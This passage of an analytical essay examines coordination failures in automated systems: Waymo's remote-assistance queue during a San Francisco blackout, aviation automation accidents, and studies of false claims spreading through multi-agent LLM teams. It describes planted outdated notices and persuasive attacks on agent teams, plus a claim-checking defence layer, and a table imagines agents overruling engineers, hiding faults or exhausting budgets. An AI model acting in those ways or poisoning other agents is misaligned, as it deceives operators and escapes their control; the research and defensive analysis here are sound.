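With 20 staff, no lasting queue forms until the rate passes 1.5 requests per car per hour. At a rate of 2, a quarter of the fleet is standing still. Doubling the staff to 40 raises the limit to 3 and cuts the wait in the blackout from 30 minutes to 10, but that still leaves half the cars stuck. The company would need 80 staff to keep up with requests during the blackout, and each of them would have only 10 minutes of work per hour in normal conditions.

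A local power cut is much easier to handle. If it affects one car in ten, those 80 cars make 480 requests an hour and the other 720 cars make 720 requests, for a total of 1,200, which is just within capacity. This is consistent with Waymo's remark that the checks had worked in smaller outages, and it shows why that success did not mean they would work in a large one.

This queue has no retry amplification of the kind that prolonged the Amazon Web Services outage, so it drains by itself once demand falls, but slowly. If the rate drops back to one request an hour while 600 cars are waiting, the staff need about 55 minutes to clear the backlog. Such a delay may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended service.

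The example's invented staffing is close to what is known of Waymo's. Waymo told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its fleet, according to CBS News. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters analysis, put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars. That is about 36 cars per person, compared with 40 in the example. Without the real request rates and handling times, nobody outside the company can reconstruct what happened that evening. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

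A commentary by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free certain cars first. Remote assistance that treats every car as an independent case is badly suited to this, because a queue of requests does not show which cars are blocking others. If the blocked cars also send requests, the jam adds to the demand for help.

### Changes since the blackout

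Waymo has since made two changes that directly affect the queue. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests. One human decision can then apply to hundreds of cars. In the example, marking the region would prevent the queue if staff did it early enough and it kept the rate below 1.5 requests an hour. However, more cars would cross dark intersections without an individual check. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had increased training for its hotline staff and begun to rank problems by priority.

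The blackout marker addresses only one kind of event. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, closed roads or crowds, and a note that the signals are out would resolve few of these requests. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

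Regulators have moved more slowly. In January 2026, the CPUC asked about the stoppages. Waymo first claimed that its figures were confidential, then released the totals but maintained that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's rulemaking. SFMTA disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with fleet size, along with joint exercises to test them. In August, commission staff approved an updated passenger safety plan for Waymo's larger service area, as recorded in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision of September 2026 in the rulemaking, covers matters such as exemptions, permits and airports but has no section on the blackout. Neither document includes a finding on why the cars stopped.

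The federal road safety regulator made a broader finding in July 2026, identifying "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. California's Senate Bill 1246 sets local penalties for companies whose cars block responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. It also requires companies to provide technicians who can come to the scene, to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure, and to report how quickly they respond to incidents. The law takes effect in July 2028.

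### Graceful extensibility

David Woods's theory of graceful extensibility describes what happens to a system near the limit of its capacity. It applies to any unit that adjusts its behaviour to events, whether a machine, a team or a company. Every unit's capacity to adapt is finite, and surprises never stop, so each unit will at some point face more than it can handle alone, which Woods calls saturation. A unit close to saturation needs neighbours that are able and willing to extend its capacity, for example by lending staff, taking over work or reducing demand. A unit without such help is brittle, meaning that it performs well up to its limit and then collapses suddenly. Woods uses the term "capacity for manoeuvre" for the room a unit has left before saturation.

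Waymo's remote staff had several kinds of neighbours that could help them. The company's managers reduced demand by suspending the service almost an hour after the surge began. Firefighters and other responders added capacity by moving cars. But the city's emergency line took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department 58% more, so this help used capacity that the city needed for elevator rescues and fires. Waymo and the city later agreed that robotaxi operations relied too heavily on first responders. An operator that counts on a neighbour's help should check that the same event will not overload that neighbour too.

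Parts of the theory cannot be disproved, because everything has finite capacity and no observation could show that surprises have ended. But a company could test the claim about sudden collapse by sending its remote staff simulated requests at a gradually increasing rate and timing the replies. If waiting times grew steadily with the load from the start, the claim would be wrong for that team. To test the role of neighbours, the company could run the same drill twice and let a second team take over requests in only one run. If the queue began to grow at the same load in both runs, the second team had not extended the first team's capacity.

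### Measuring capacity for manoeuvre

The simplest measure is unused capacity. In the example, the staff can handle 1,200 requests an hour and receive 800, so demand can rise by half before they reach their limit. Average reply time is a poor measure of this margin because replies stay fast until it is almost gone.

An operator also needs to know how quickly the margin can disappear. If a blackout raised demand steadily from 800 to 4,800 requests an hour over twenty minutes, demand would exceed the staff's capacity after two minutes. Reserve workers who need half an hour to log in would find hundreds of cars already waiting. Capacity for manoeuvre therefore depends on how long a unit has before it saturates and how long its neighbours take to help. Waymo had more time than the company in this example, because the first signals went dark around noon and the surge came at about 5 PM.

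Outsiders can observe some of this without access to a company's systems. During an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. The city resolved the problem only after the mayor sent a text, as happened again in December. One of Waymo's channels for urgent help was therefore already failing six months before the blackout. The episode does not show how busy the staff who remotely assist the cars were, because the hotline is a separate service.

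All such measurements assume a particular disturbance, and nobody knows how many requests each car would make in an event that no one has imagined. Spare staff help in more kinds of events than a blackout marker does, but they cost more and sit idle for longer.

### Can the theory predict anything?

In hindsight, the remote staff are easy to identify as the unit that saturated. Before the blackout, the theory would not have singled them out from the charging depots, the mobile network, the hotline and the tow trucks, or given the load at which they would fail. Engadget reports that during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic until their batteries ran down, so a different resource ran out. An analyst could describe both events as saturation. If the cars had coped, the same analyst could have credited the neighbours with extending them. Because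 the theory can accommodate every outcome, it does not predict which one will occur.

Defenders of the theory can reply that it tells an operator what to measure, and that the measurements yield predictions without anyone having to foresee a substation fire. Anyone who knew the staffing and request rates in the example could calculate in advance that the service would fail above 1.5 requests per car per hour. They could also predict that a company with a large reserve and slow procedures would do worse than one with a small reserve that it can call on at once.

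This reply only partly succeeds. The limit of 1.5 comes from queueing arithmetic, which engineers used long before Woods. His theory adds the claim that the behaviour of neighbours determines whether a saturated unit collapses. One evening in San Francisco cannot test that claim, because there is no comparable city where the neighbours behaved differently. A proper test would record several operators' spare capacity and arrangements for outside help before the next large outage, then check whether those with the least of both failed first. The response times that California will require from 2028 would supply part of the evidence, but researchers would also need the staffing ratios that Waymo declined to give the supervisors.

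## Eighteen aviation incidents and the coordination of automated systems

Commercial aircraft have carried multiple automated systems for decades, and investigators publish detailed accounts of their accidents. Woods draws on this record in the December 2025 talk where he also discussed the AWS outage. His main evidence is *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (Rayo and colleagues, 2025), which re-analyses eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The systems studied are conventional flight automation without language models.

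### Following the automation instead of the crew

Rayo and colleagues used process tracing, which means reconstructing a case step by step to find out how each event led to the next. They followed the automation rather than the crew, tracing how mismatches arose between the people, the machines and the actual situation, and how the people and machines resolved them. A reconstruction that follows the crew tends to end with something a pilot failed to notice. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA paper, cites analyses that implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents.

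In his talk, Woods doesn't name the eighteen flights, give the criteria for selecting them, or say how many cases support each finding. His account therefore shows which mechanisms the researchers found, but not how common each one was, even within the sample. The table lists the main mechanisms, with invented parallels among AI agents.

| Finding in aircraft | Possible parallel among AI agents |
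|---|---|
| Automation overrules the crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation | A deployment agent reverses an engineer's emergency change because it differs from the approved settings |
| One system hides another's misbehaviour | A reporting agent averages two contradictory stock figures, so nobody notices that one source is broken |
| One system compensates for another until recovery becomes harder | An agent keeps renting servers to offset another agent's wasteful queries until the budget runs out |
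| An automated safeguard gives a false alarm | A monitoring agent reports a healthy payment service as faulty, and staff switch it off |
| Hidden links turn redundant parts into a single point of failure | Two checking agents rely on the same outdated database |
| The crew cannot tell which system has authority over a function | Two agents can issue refunds, and staff do not know which one is doing so |
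| Misbehaviour speeds up events and leaves less time for diagnosis | An agent sends orders faster than staff can cancel them |

Compensation is the least obvious of these dangers, because the system that compensates is working correctly. In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when the reading of one of its two radio altimeters dropped from nearly 2,000 feet to below zero. The autothrottle used that altimeter and cut the engines to idle, as it would for a landing. The autopilot used the other altimeter, which worked, and kept raising the nose to hold the approach path. The path therefore looked normal while the aircraft lost speed. The aircraft then stalled too low to recover, and nine people died.

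### A false reading aboard the 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people and illustrate several more of the findings, whether or not they are among the eighteen cases. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that it is too high. The aircraft has two such sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time. In the Ethiopian accident, the failure spread as follows:

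1. One sensor began to report that the nose was far too high, although the aircraft was flying normally.
2. MCAS acted on the reading and tilted the horizontal stabilizer, a large surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots pulled the nose up. MCAS could stop after ten seconds, but it started again five seconds later because the false reading had not changed.
4. The pilots cut the electric power to the stabilizer, as a procedure written after the first crash required. This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the switches that pilots normally use to adjust the stabilizer.
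5. They tried to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed too hard against it.
6. They turned the electric power back on to regain their switches. MCAS came back with it and pushed the nose down again.

MCAS did what its designers had specified for an aircraft with its nose too high. Woods cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot check whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. The pilots could see that something was wrong, but cutting power to the faulty automation also cut power to their best means of undoing what it had done. A safeguard, the alert for disagreement between the two sensors, did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing knew this before the first crash, but the US aviation regulator learned of it only afterwards.

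A program that compared both sensors would probably have prevented both crashes, so it is fair to call MCAS an ordinary design error with an ordinary remedy. But that remedy relies on redundancy, and Rayo and colleagues found that complex automation can hide links that make redundant parts fail together.

### How redundancy disappears

An invented example shows how much protection such a link can remove. A company uses AI agents to check invoices, and each agent misses 500 of every 10,000 errors. If the misses are independent, a second agent misses 5% of the 500 errors that the first one missed, which leaves 25. But suppose all the agents use the same outdated price list, which makes them all miss the same 100 errors. Each agent still misses 500 in total, made up of those 100 and 400 of the other 9,900.

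| Number of checkers | Errors that all miss, independent checkers | Errors that all miss, shared price list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 25 | 116 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 |

With the shared list, more than four times as many errors get past two checkers, and a third checker hardly helps. Testing each agent alone gives 500 misses in either case, so it cannot reveal that the checkers tend to miss the same errors. An operator could detect this by planting known errors and counting how many get past both checkers. A count near 116 instead of 25 would show that the checkers depend on something in common, though not what it is. To find the cause, the operator could give one checker a different price list, then a different model, and repeat the count each time.

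### What a sample of accidents can support

Rayo and colleagues word nearly every finding as something automation "can" do. Eighteen cases are enough to support such claims, since one well-documented accident proves that a mechanism exists. The sample cannot show how often the mechanism operates or whether automation does more harm than good, because it excludes flights on which automation prevented an accident.

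The study's title mentions help as well as hindrance, but all six headline findings that Woods presents describe difficulties. These findings alone give an incomplete picture of automation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*, commercial aviation became significantly safer over the two decades before 2019, even though automation contributed to several major accidents. In testimony to Congress, the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley cited a list of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines in a period that began in 1972, very few for the number of flights. The NASA paper criticises the opposite error, in which designers conclude from accident statistics that the human role should shrink, without data on how often people keep flights safe.

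Researchers also disagree about what lessons to draw from such accidents. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main task is to specify what the interface shows the crew, which should include the automation's goal, whether its data are valid, whether it is close to a limit and how to intervene. On this view, a clear message that the autothrottle had begun to land the aircraft might have saved the Turkish flight.

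The Ethiopian accident is harder to explain in this way. The pilots had a procedure for MCAS and used it, but still lacked the means to recover. Better information in the first seconds might have led them to act before the aircraft was flying too fast, so the case doesn't refute the interface view. But it shows that information is of little use to an operator who no longer has effective control. A taxonomy by Skraaning and colleagues, summarised in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024), allows for both explanations. It distinguishes between failures of single components, failures that arise between systems, and designs that misjudge what people can do.

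### Woods's five proposals

Joint activity is work in which people and machines have to coordinate because the actions of each affect what the others can do. In aviation research, the idea behind it dates back at least to 1998, when Woods and Nadine Sarter's *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* treated cockpit problems as breakdowns in coordination rather than as too much automation or human error. Woods now makes five proposals for networks of people and software agents. He describes them mostly in general terms, so the examples below of what an operator would have to do are illustrations.

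He begins with more studies like that of Rayo and colleagues. An operator would need to record what each agent received, what it did, which permissions it had at the time and what the staff could see. The records should include disturbances that ended well, which the aviation sample lacks.

Another proposal is to manage the configuration of agents (which agents are active, and their goals and permissions) as conditions change. On aircraft, the crew do this with little support, and control sometimes passes to them late and abruptly. An operator of AI agents would need an up-to-date register of which agent may change what, and a person with the authority to alter it during an incident. It is clear from the Ethiopian accident that staff must also be able to stop one agent without losing the tools they need to repair its work.

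Woods also wants operators to see what the agents will do next. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for the US Army, likewise concludes that people need projections of what automation is about to do. In the booking network, the inventory agent might announce that it will release a room at 18:01 unless payment arrives, while the payment agent expects to reach the request at 18:03. Each plan is reasonable alone, but the two conflict, and a shared timeline would show this before anyone lost a room. Woods calls such displays What's Next Diagrams and concedes that only custom-made examples exist, with no tools that work at scale. A language-model agent may also depart from the plan it has announced. An operator could block every unannounced action, but the agent would then be less able to respond to surprises.

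His fourth proposal is to adapt before saturation, using the capacity for manoeuvre that the remote staff in San Francisco ran out of. If people must approve the agents' riskier actions, an operator could accept new tasks more slowly once the approval queue starts to grow, while the staff still have time to think.

The last proposal is joint activity testing, which assesses how well agents coordinate when an event disrupts work under way and how well they resume afterwards. For example, a tester could disconnect the payment agent for ten minutes in the middle of 200 bookings, reconnect it, and check whether every charge matches a room. A test that starts with all agents idle would miss half-finished bookings, which are the most likely source of double charges.

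Some of this work can begin on paper. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) recommends drawing a diagram of the activity and tracing each failure to its causes upstream and its effects downstream. Its example is an imaginary AI system for scheduling runways, based on a real incident in December 2023 in which a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. The analysts ask whether each step makes a failure larger or smaller. If the scheduler keeps revising its schedule, a next step that ignores small changes will steady the output, while another unstable step may make the swings worse. The method gives no fixed procedure for this, so the result depends on what the analysts think to include.

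Tests also need to include people. Woods reports a study in which AI assistance helped or harmed depending on the difficulty of the problem, and explanations from the AI did not improve the joint result. An operator who tested only easy cases might miss the harm. Woods does not compare AI operators who adopted his five proposals with others who did not, so the proposals' benefit for networks of AI agents remains a prediction.

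### Do the findings carry over to AI agents?

The strongest reason to expect similar failures among AI agents is that these failures occurred in flight automation, which faces much more scrutiny. The US aviation regulator's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (FAA, 2025) covers the approval of highly automated systems, the certification of aircraft, and the pilots and operators who use them. AI agents need no comparable approval by default. If hidden links between systems can go unnoticed during certification, they can presumably also go unnoticed in a network that nobody has reviewed as a whole.

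The methods carry over less easily. Flight software produces the same outputs whenever it has the same inputs and starting state, so engineers can reproduce a failure by replaying recorded data. A language-model agent may act differently on identical input, so investigators may be unable to reproduce its failure, and testers need many runs where one might have been enough. The links between aircraft systems change only when engineers modify the design, whereas an agent may create a new dependency mid-task by calling an unfamiliar tool.

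AI agents might handle faulty sensor readings better than the autothrottle near Amsterdam, which had no way to check an altimeter reading that fell 2,000 feet in an instant. A language-model agent could compare the reading with other evidence and reject it. But its judgement could also be wrong, and other agents and people would find its next action harder to anticipate than the autothrottle's.

The role of the crew is the largest difference between aviation and agent networks. Rayo and colleagues found that pilots play a central part in resolving misbehaviour by reconfiguring the automation, and an airliner has two trained pilots aboard throughout the flight. In an agent network, one employee may supervise hundreds of agents, or nobody may be watching. An aircraft also cannot stop in mid-air, while a booking network can usually pause for an hour with little harm. The findings about time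 pressure therefore apply mainly to agents whose actions are fast and hard to reverse, such as those that move money or change cloud settings.

Aviation is beginning to adopt AI. In *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Smith, Roth and colleagues (2025) advise the regulator on using AI in information automation for air traffic control, where it would inform people rather than steer aircraft. But Rayo and colleagues found that even information automation can affect control automation through several direct and indirect paths. Before exempting an agent from joint testing because it only gives advice, an operator should find out which people or systems act on that advice.

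## How one false statement spreads through six agent frameworks

Investigators could trace the faulty altimeter reading near Amsterdam along connections on a diagram. Language-model agents instead send each other sentences, which the recipient can ignore, repeat or build on. An agent that accepts a false statement keeps working and passes it on, unlike one that fails at random and stops contributing. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false statement in teams of language-model agents and counted how many agents came to rely on it.

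### One outdated notice

The researchers built their teams with six frameworks, which are software packages for dividing a task among several agents. A typical team had a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a reviewer. They put a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved into the standing instructions of one agent, usually the one that acts first. At each step they recorded coverage, the share of agents whose output used the notice. Mentions that rejected it did not count.

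| Framework | Topology | Agents | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| Camel | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

In the chains, each agent reads the work of the agents before it, so coverage rose one agent at a time. In the stars, a manager hands out the work, and coverage jumped as soon as the manager used the notice. In the meshes, all agents read a shared conversation, and the notice spread almost at once. Five of the six teams reached 100% coverage, even though they included reviewers.

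These figures describe an error that the agents had good reason to trust. Agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions, and a reviewer who sees only colleagues' work has little way of discovering that a notice is out of date. When Xie and colleagues instead put a plainly worded false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the final output in at most 12% of runs in 17 of 18 combinations of framework and task. In the remaining combination, multi-step mathematics in MetaGPT, it did so in 47% of runs. Deliberate attacks succeeded far more often, because an attacker can make a false claim sound authoritative. An accidental error can also seem authoritative, as when an outdated wiki page misled an Amazon engineer.

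The paper does not name the language model that ran the agents, so readers cannot judge whether a stronger model would have questioned the notice. The paper names GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and DeBERTa-v3-small, a text classifier, only as parts of a system for checking messages.

### Managers, workers and late corrections

In a star, an error spreads much further from the manager (the hub) than from a worker (a leaf). In LangGraph, coverage reached 100% when the researchers gave the notice to the manager, compared with 9.7% when they gave it to a worker. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. Workers in these teams communicate mainly through the manager, so an error in one worker spreads only if the manager accepts it.

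Containment alone doesn't explain why the leaf figures are so low, because in a team of four, a single worker who relies on the notice already brings the figure to 25%. Some of the seeded workers may have ignored the notice, or the manager may never have called on them. In either case the error never began to spread, so the results may overstate how well a manager filters errors that a worker has adopted.

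Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. Later agents turn an early error into design decisions, code and test criteria, so a correction eventually contradicts a whole set of consistent documents. As evidence, they report that the error had been present in 1.0 rounds of work before an intervention at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4 and 3.9 before one at step 6. The argument is plausible, but this count was almost certain to rise with later interventions because it measures how long the error had been present. Better evidence would be the share of corrections that succeeded at each step, or the amount of work that agents had to redo.

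### A threshold for spreading errors

To explain the results, Xie and colleagues adapt an epidemic model. Each agent has an adoption probability *s*, the chance that it currently relies on the false claim. The transmission rate *β* is the chance that one agent relying on the claim causes a particular reader to adopt it in one step. The correction rate *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one step.

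An agent can avoid adopting the claim only if every agent it reads fails to pass it on. If it reads two agents that both rely on the claim and *β* is 0.37, it escapes with a probability of 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40 and adopts the claim with a probability of 0.60. In general:

next *s* = (1 − *δ*)*s* + (1 − *s*) × [1 − product of (1 − *βs*ⱼ) over all agents *j* that it reads]

The first part is the chance that the agent already relied on the claim and has kept it. The second is the chance that it did not rely on the claim before and adopts it now.

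At the start of an outbreak, all the probabilities are small and their products are negligible. The rule then becomes linear:

next *s* ≈ (1 − *δ*)*s* + *β* × (sum of *s*ⱼ over all agents *j* that it reads)

Let *A* be a matrix with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere, and let *ρ* be its spectral radius. The growth factor per step is 1 − *δ* + *βρ*, so a small error grows if *βρ* is greater than *δ*. The booking and payment agents failed this same test, applied there to waiting requests instead of false claims.

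In a mesh of five agents, each agent reads the other four, so *ρ* is 4. For this case the paper gives fitted values of *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. If one agent relies on the claim at the start, then after one step it still relies on it with a probability of 0.975, and each of the other four has adopted it with a probability of 0.37. The expected number of agents relying on the claim therefore grows from 1 to 0.975 + 4 × 0.37 = 2.455 in one step. The table continues the calculation with both rules.

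| Step | Agents relying on the claim, linear rule | Agents relying on the claim, full model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 36.3 | 4.8 |

At step 2, the linear rule already predicts more affected agents than the team has. The full model levels off at about 97% coverage, close to the 98% the researchers observed.

Under the same condition, better correction alone could not stop the growth, because *βρ* is 1.48 and the probability of correction cannot exceed 1. Even if the operator halved *β*, agents would need a roughly 75% chance of dropping the claim at each step. With the correction rate unchanged, *β* would have to fall below 0.00625, about a sixtieth of its fitted value.

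These fitted values are weak evidence about belief, however. They come from a separate calibration in which five agents interacted for five rounds, with 20 runs for each topology. The researchers planted a random codeword rather than a false claim, and counted an agent as infected if it repeated the codeword exactly. The agents had no reason to correct a meaningless codeword, so a correction rate near zero is unsurprising.

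### Where the threshold fails

Comparing three topologies from the calibration shows a larger problem. The spectral radii below follow from the links listed in the paper's appendix, and the growth factors follow from those radii and the fitted rates.

| Topology | *β* | *δ* | Spectral radius | Growth factor | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 2.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.46 | 98% |
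| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 | 92% |

According to the appendix, each agent in the chain sends messages only to the next one. No message can return to an earlier agent, so the matrix representing these connections has a spectral radius of 0. (The appendix and the main text use opposite conventions for the matrix's rows and columns, but this does not affect the eigenvalues.) The threshold condition would require 0 to be greater than 0.005, so it predicts that the error will fade, but coverage reached 92%.

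The full model describes the chain well. If only the first agent starts with the codeword, the expected number of infected agents rises from 1 to 1.9, 2.8, 3.7 and 4.7 over four steps, reaching 93% of the team, because each agent keeps the codeword while passing it on. Once the last agent has it, no agents are left to infect, and coverage declines by about 0.5% a step. The spectral radius correctly describes this slow decline, but a team of five finishes its work before the decline matters. The booking network without its return link behaved similarly: the payment agent's excess rose from 100 to 120 before it died away.

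MetaGPT and LangChain also pass work in only one direction, and the outdated notice reached 100% of MetaGPT's agents and 89% of LangChain's. The condition therefore fails for this notice as well as for the codeword. An operator who used the condition to choose a topology would prefer the chain, and the error would still reach nearly every agent.

The star and the mesh are consistent with the condition but barely test it, because both are so far above the threshold that almost any model of contagion would predict growth. A real test would need teams close to the threshold, with errors dying out just below it and spreading just above it. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

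The linear model underestimates how much more an error spreads from a hub than from a leaf. In a star with one manager and three workers, it predicts that an error at the hub will eventually produce about 1.7 times as many adoptions as one at a leaf, but the observed ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. One likely reason is that the model uses the same *β* for every link, although a worker may follow a manager's instructions more readily than a manager accepts a worker's report.

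The fitted rates also suggest that a solo test may not show a developer how much error an agent will pass on in a team. *β* is 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the mesh, although the paper treats *β* as a property of the agents that can be controlled separately from *A*, a property of the architecture. If the same model ran both teams, a rate measured in one would be wrong by a factor of about 2.5 in the other. An agent may copy nearly everything in a message when it has only one to read, but less when it has four. Part of the difference could also come from the fitting method, which gives every agent the same initial probability and so doesn't account for which agent received the codeword first.

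### Growth and accumulation

In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) found a similar conflict, which they called the "stability paradox". Their agents all ran on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had to follow fixed rules to update a number, a letter and a level over 12 steps. In the chain, one agent made each update. In the star, four agents proposed an update and a judge decided. In the mesh, four agents made proposals, read one another's, revised them and took a majority vote.

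The researchers ran each topology 100 times and added up the differences between the team's number and the correct one. The chain had an average total error of 2,094, compared with 1,184 for the star and 1,241 for the mesh. Yet the chain also had the smallest spectral radius, 1 as opposed to 10 for each of the others. (They calculated it from a matrix that sums each agent's influence over all future steps, with a discount of 10% a step, so the values differ from those of *A*.)

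The spectral radius describes what happens to an error already in the system, while the total error also depends on how many new errors enter. In this invented example, agents pass a number along for 12 steps, changing it only by mistake. The figures are typical errors in the final number.

| Source of error | One agent per step | Average of four agents per step |
|---|---|---|
| One error of 10 in the original input | 10 | 10 |
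| A new random error of about 10 from each agent | 35 | 17 |
| A new random error of about 10 at each step, the same for all agents | 35 | 35 |
| An error of 10 in the same direction from every agent | 120 | 120 |

A growth factor of 1 correctly describes the first row, where the error neither grows nor shrinks. It gives no information about the other rows. Random errors partly cancel, so they grow with the square root of the number of steps, and averaging across four independent agents halves them. Averaging does not help when all agents make the same mistake.

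Parks and Alharthi explain their results with the model in the second row, which predicts that the chain's error will be twice that of the other topologies. The chain's observed error was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's. They attribute the gap to sampling variation, but shared mistakes would also reduce the ratio. The paper puts the correlation between agents' errors at no more than about 0.06, but its formula gives about 0.09 for the star and 0.13 for the mesh, so shared mistakes may matter more than the paper suggests.

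The experiment is weaker evidence for a paradox than the name implies. All three teams hand a result from one step to the next 12 times, so the star and the mesh are also chains, but of groups instead of single agents. The chain's matrix describes the links between steps, while the other two matrices describe the links within a step, so the spectral radii are not comparable. At each step, the chain also called the language model only once, while the star called it five times and the mesh eight times, so extra attempts may explain much of the improvement.

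The proposed remedies do not fully work either. Parks and Alharthi multiply the spectral radius by a factor for averaging and write that the corrected index ranks the topologies in the right order, but with their own figures the chain scores 1 and the others at least 5, so the chain still looks the most stable. Their best predictor was the condition number, a measure of how unevenly a matrix stretches different disturbances. It correctly ranked the chain as least sensitive to a changed input and the star as most sensitive. But a random ranking of three topologies would be right one time in six, and the difference between the chain (238) and the mesh (247) was tiny compared with the variation between runs.

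Those sensitivity figures also cast doubt on the noise model's assumption that errors do not grow as agents pass them on. The researchers changed the input by only 15, but even in the chain the final number changed by 238 on average. The task's rules can make errors grow, because the letter depends on whether the number is below 70, and the letter determines whether the next agent multiplies by 1.25 or 0.75. A small mistake near 70 can therefore become a large one at the next step. Random differences between runs may also account for some of the change.

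Control engineers call a system input-to-state stable if the effect of its starting error dies out and disturbances of limited size can push it only a limited distance off course. Suppose a system keeps 80% of its error at each step and adds a new error of at most 10. In the long run, its error cannot exceed 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50. If it keeps 99.5%, as the fitted chain does, the limit is 2,000. It is still formally stable, but the guarantee is of little use for a job with 12 steps.

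*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of networked and physical control systems, applies this concept to language models. In its scheme, the model is a slow supervisor that sets targets or limits for a fast conventional controller. Du and Chan treat a slow answer as a delay, a false answer as a disturbance, and a failed call as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its last setting. If the controller has input-to-state stability and the model's large errors are rare enough, the whole system should usually stay within a range that depends on the size of the errors and the time between the model's decisions. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem" and regard the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

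The scheme suits numerical settings. If a model may set a building's temperature only between 18 and 22 degrees, its choice can never be more than 4 degrees from the best setting in that range. A false statement about which data source to use can't be measured on such a scale, so operators of agents that exchange text have to limit these errors another way, such as by checking each statement before other agents read it.

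### Checking claims before they spread

Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that intercepts every message between agents and leaves the topology unchanged. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into single claims.
2. DeBERTa-v3-small compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims.
3. The layer passes on claims that the record supports and blocks those that contradict it.
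4. It labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against a knowledge base, depending on the mode.
5. If it has blocked anything, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version.

After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer drops the blocked claim and lets the rest of the message through, so one disputed claim cannot hold up the team forever. The layer also records where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. An investigator can use this record, or rebuild one from old message logs, to trace a false claim to the agent that introduced it.

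The fast mode labels uncertain claims without checking them. The balanced mode checks uncertain claims from influential agents, such as managers, and the strict mode checks all uncertain claims. The researchers tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph with planted false claims, both plain and persuasive. As a baseline, they asked each agent to review its own message before sending it. The table gives averages over these tests. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.

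| Protection | Runs with no false claim in the final output | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 101 | 13,212 |
| Layer, fast mode | 89% | 150 | 20,789 |
| Layer, balanced mode | 93% | 179 | 30,947 |
| Layer, strict mode | 94% | 215 | 56,314 |

The fast mode provides most of the benefit. The strict mode uses almost three times as many tokens to protect another 5% of runs. Even the fast mode takes much more time and many more tokens than no protection. In a related test, unprotected teams finished in about 41 seconds and used 7,365 tokens.

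Two other baselines show why an operator should not count blocked errors alone, since a team that produces nothing also produces no errors. AGrail, which replaces messages it judges unsafe with a placeholder, kept the false claim out of about 79% of final outputs. A method that restricts which agent may act after which kept it out of 76%. But teams with these protections safely completed only 11% and 16% of their tasks, compared with about 88% to 93% for the three modes of the layer.

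The researchers also removed parts of the layer to see which ones mattered. When the layer detected false claims but did not block them, only 3% of runs ended without the false claim, about the same as with no protection. When it judged whole messages instead of single claims, 40% of runs ended without it.

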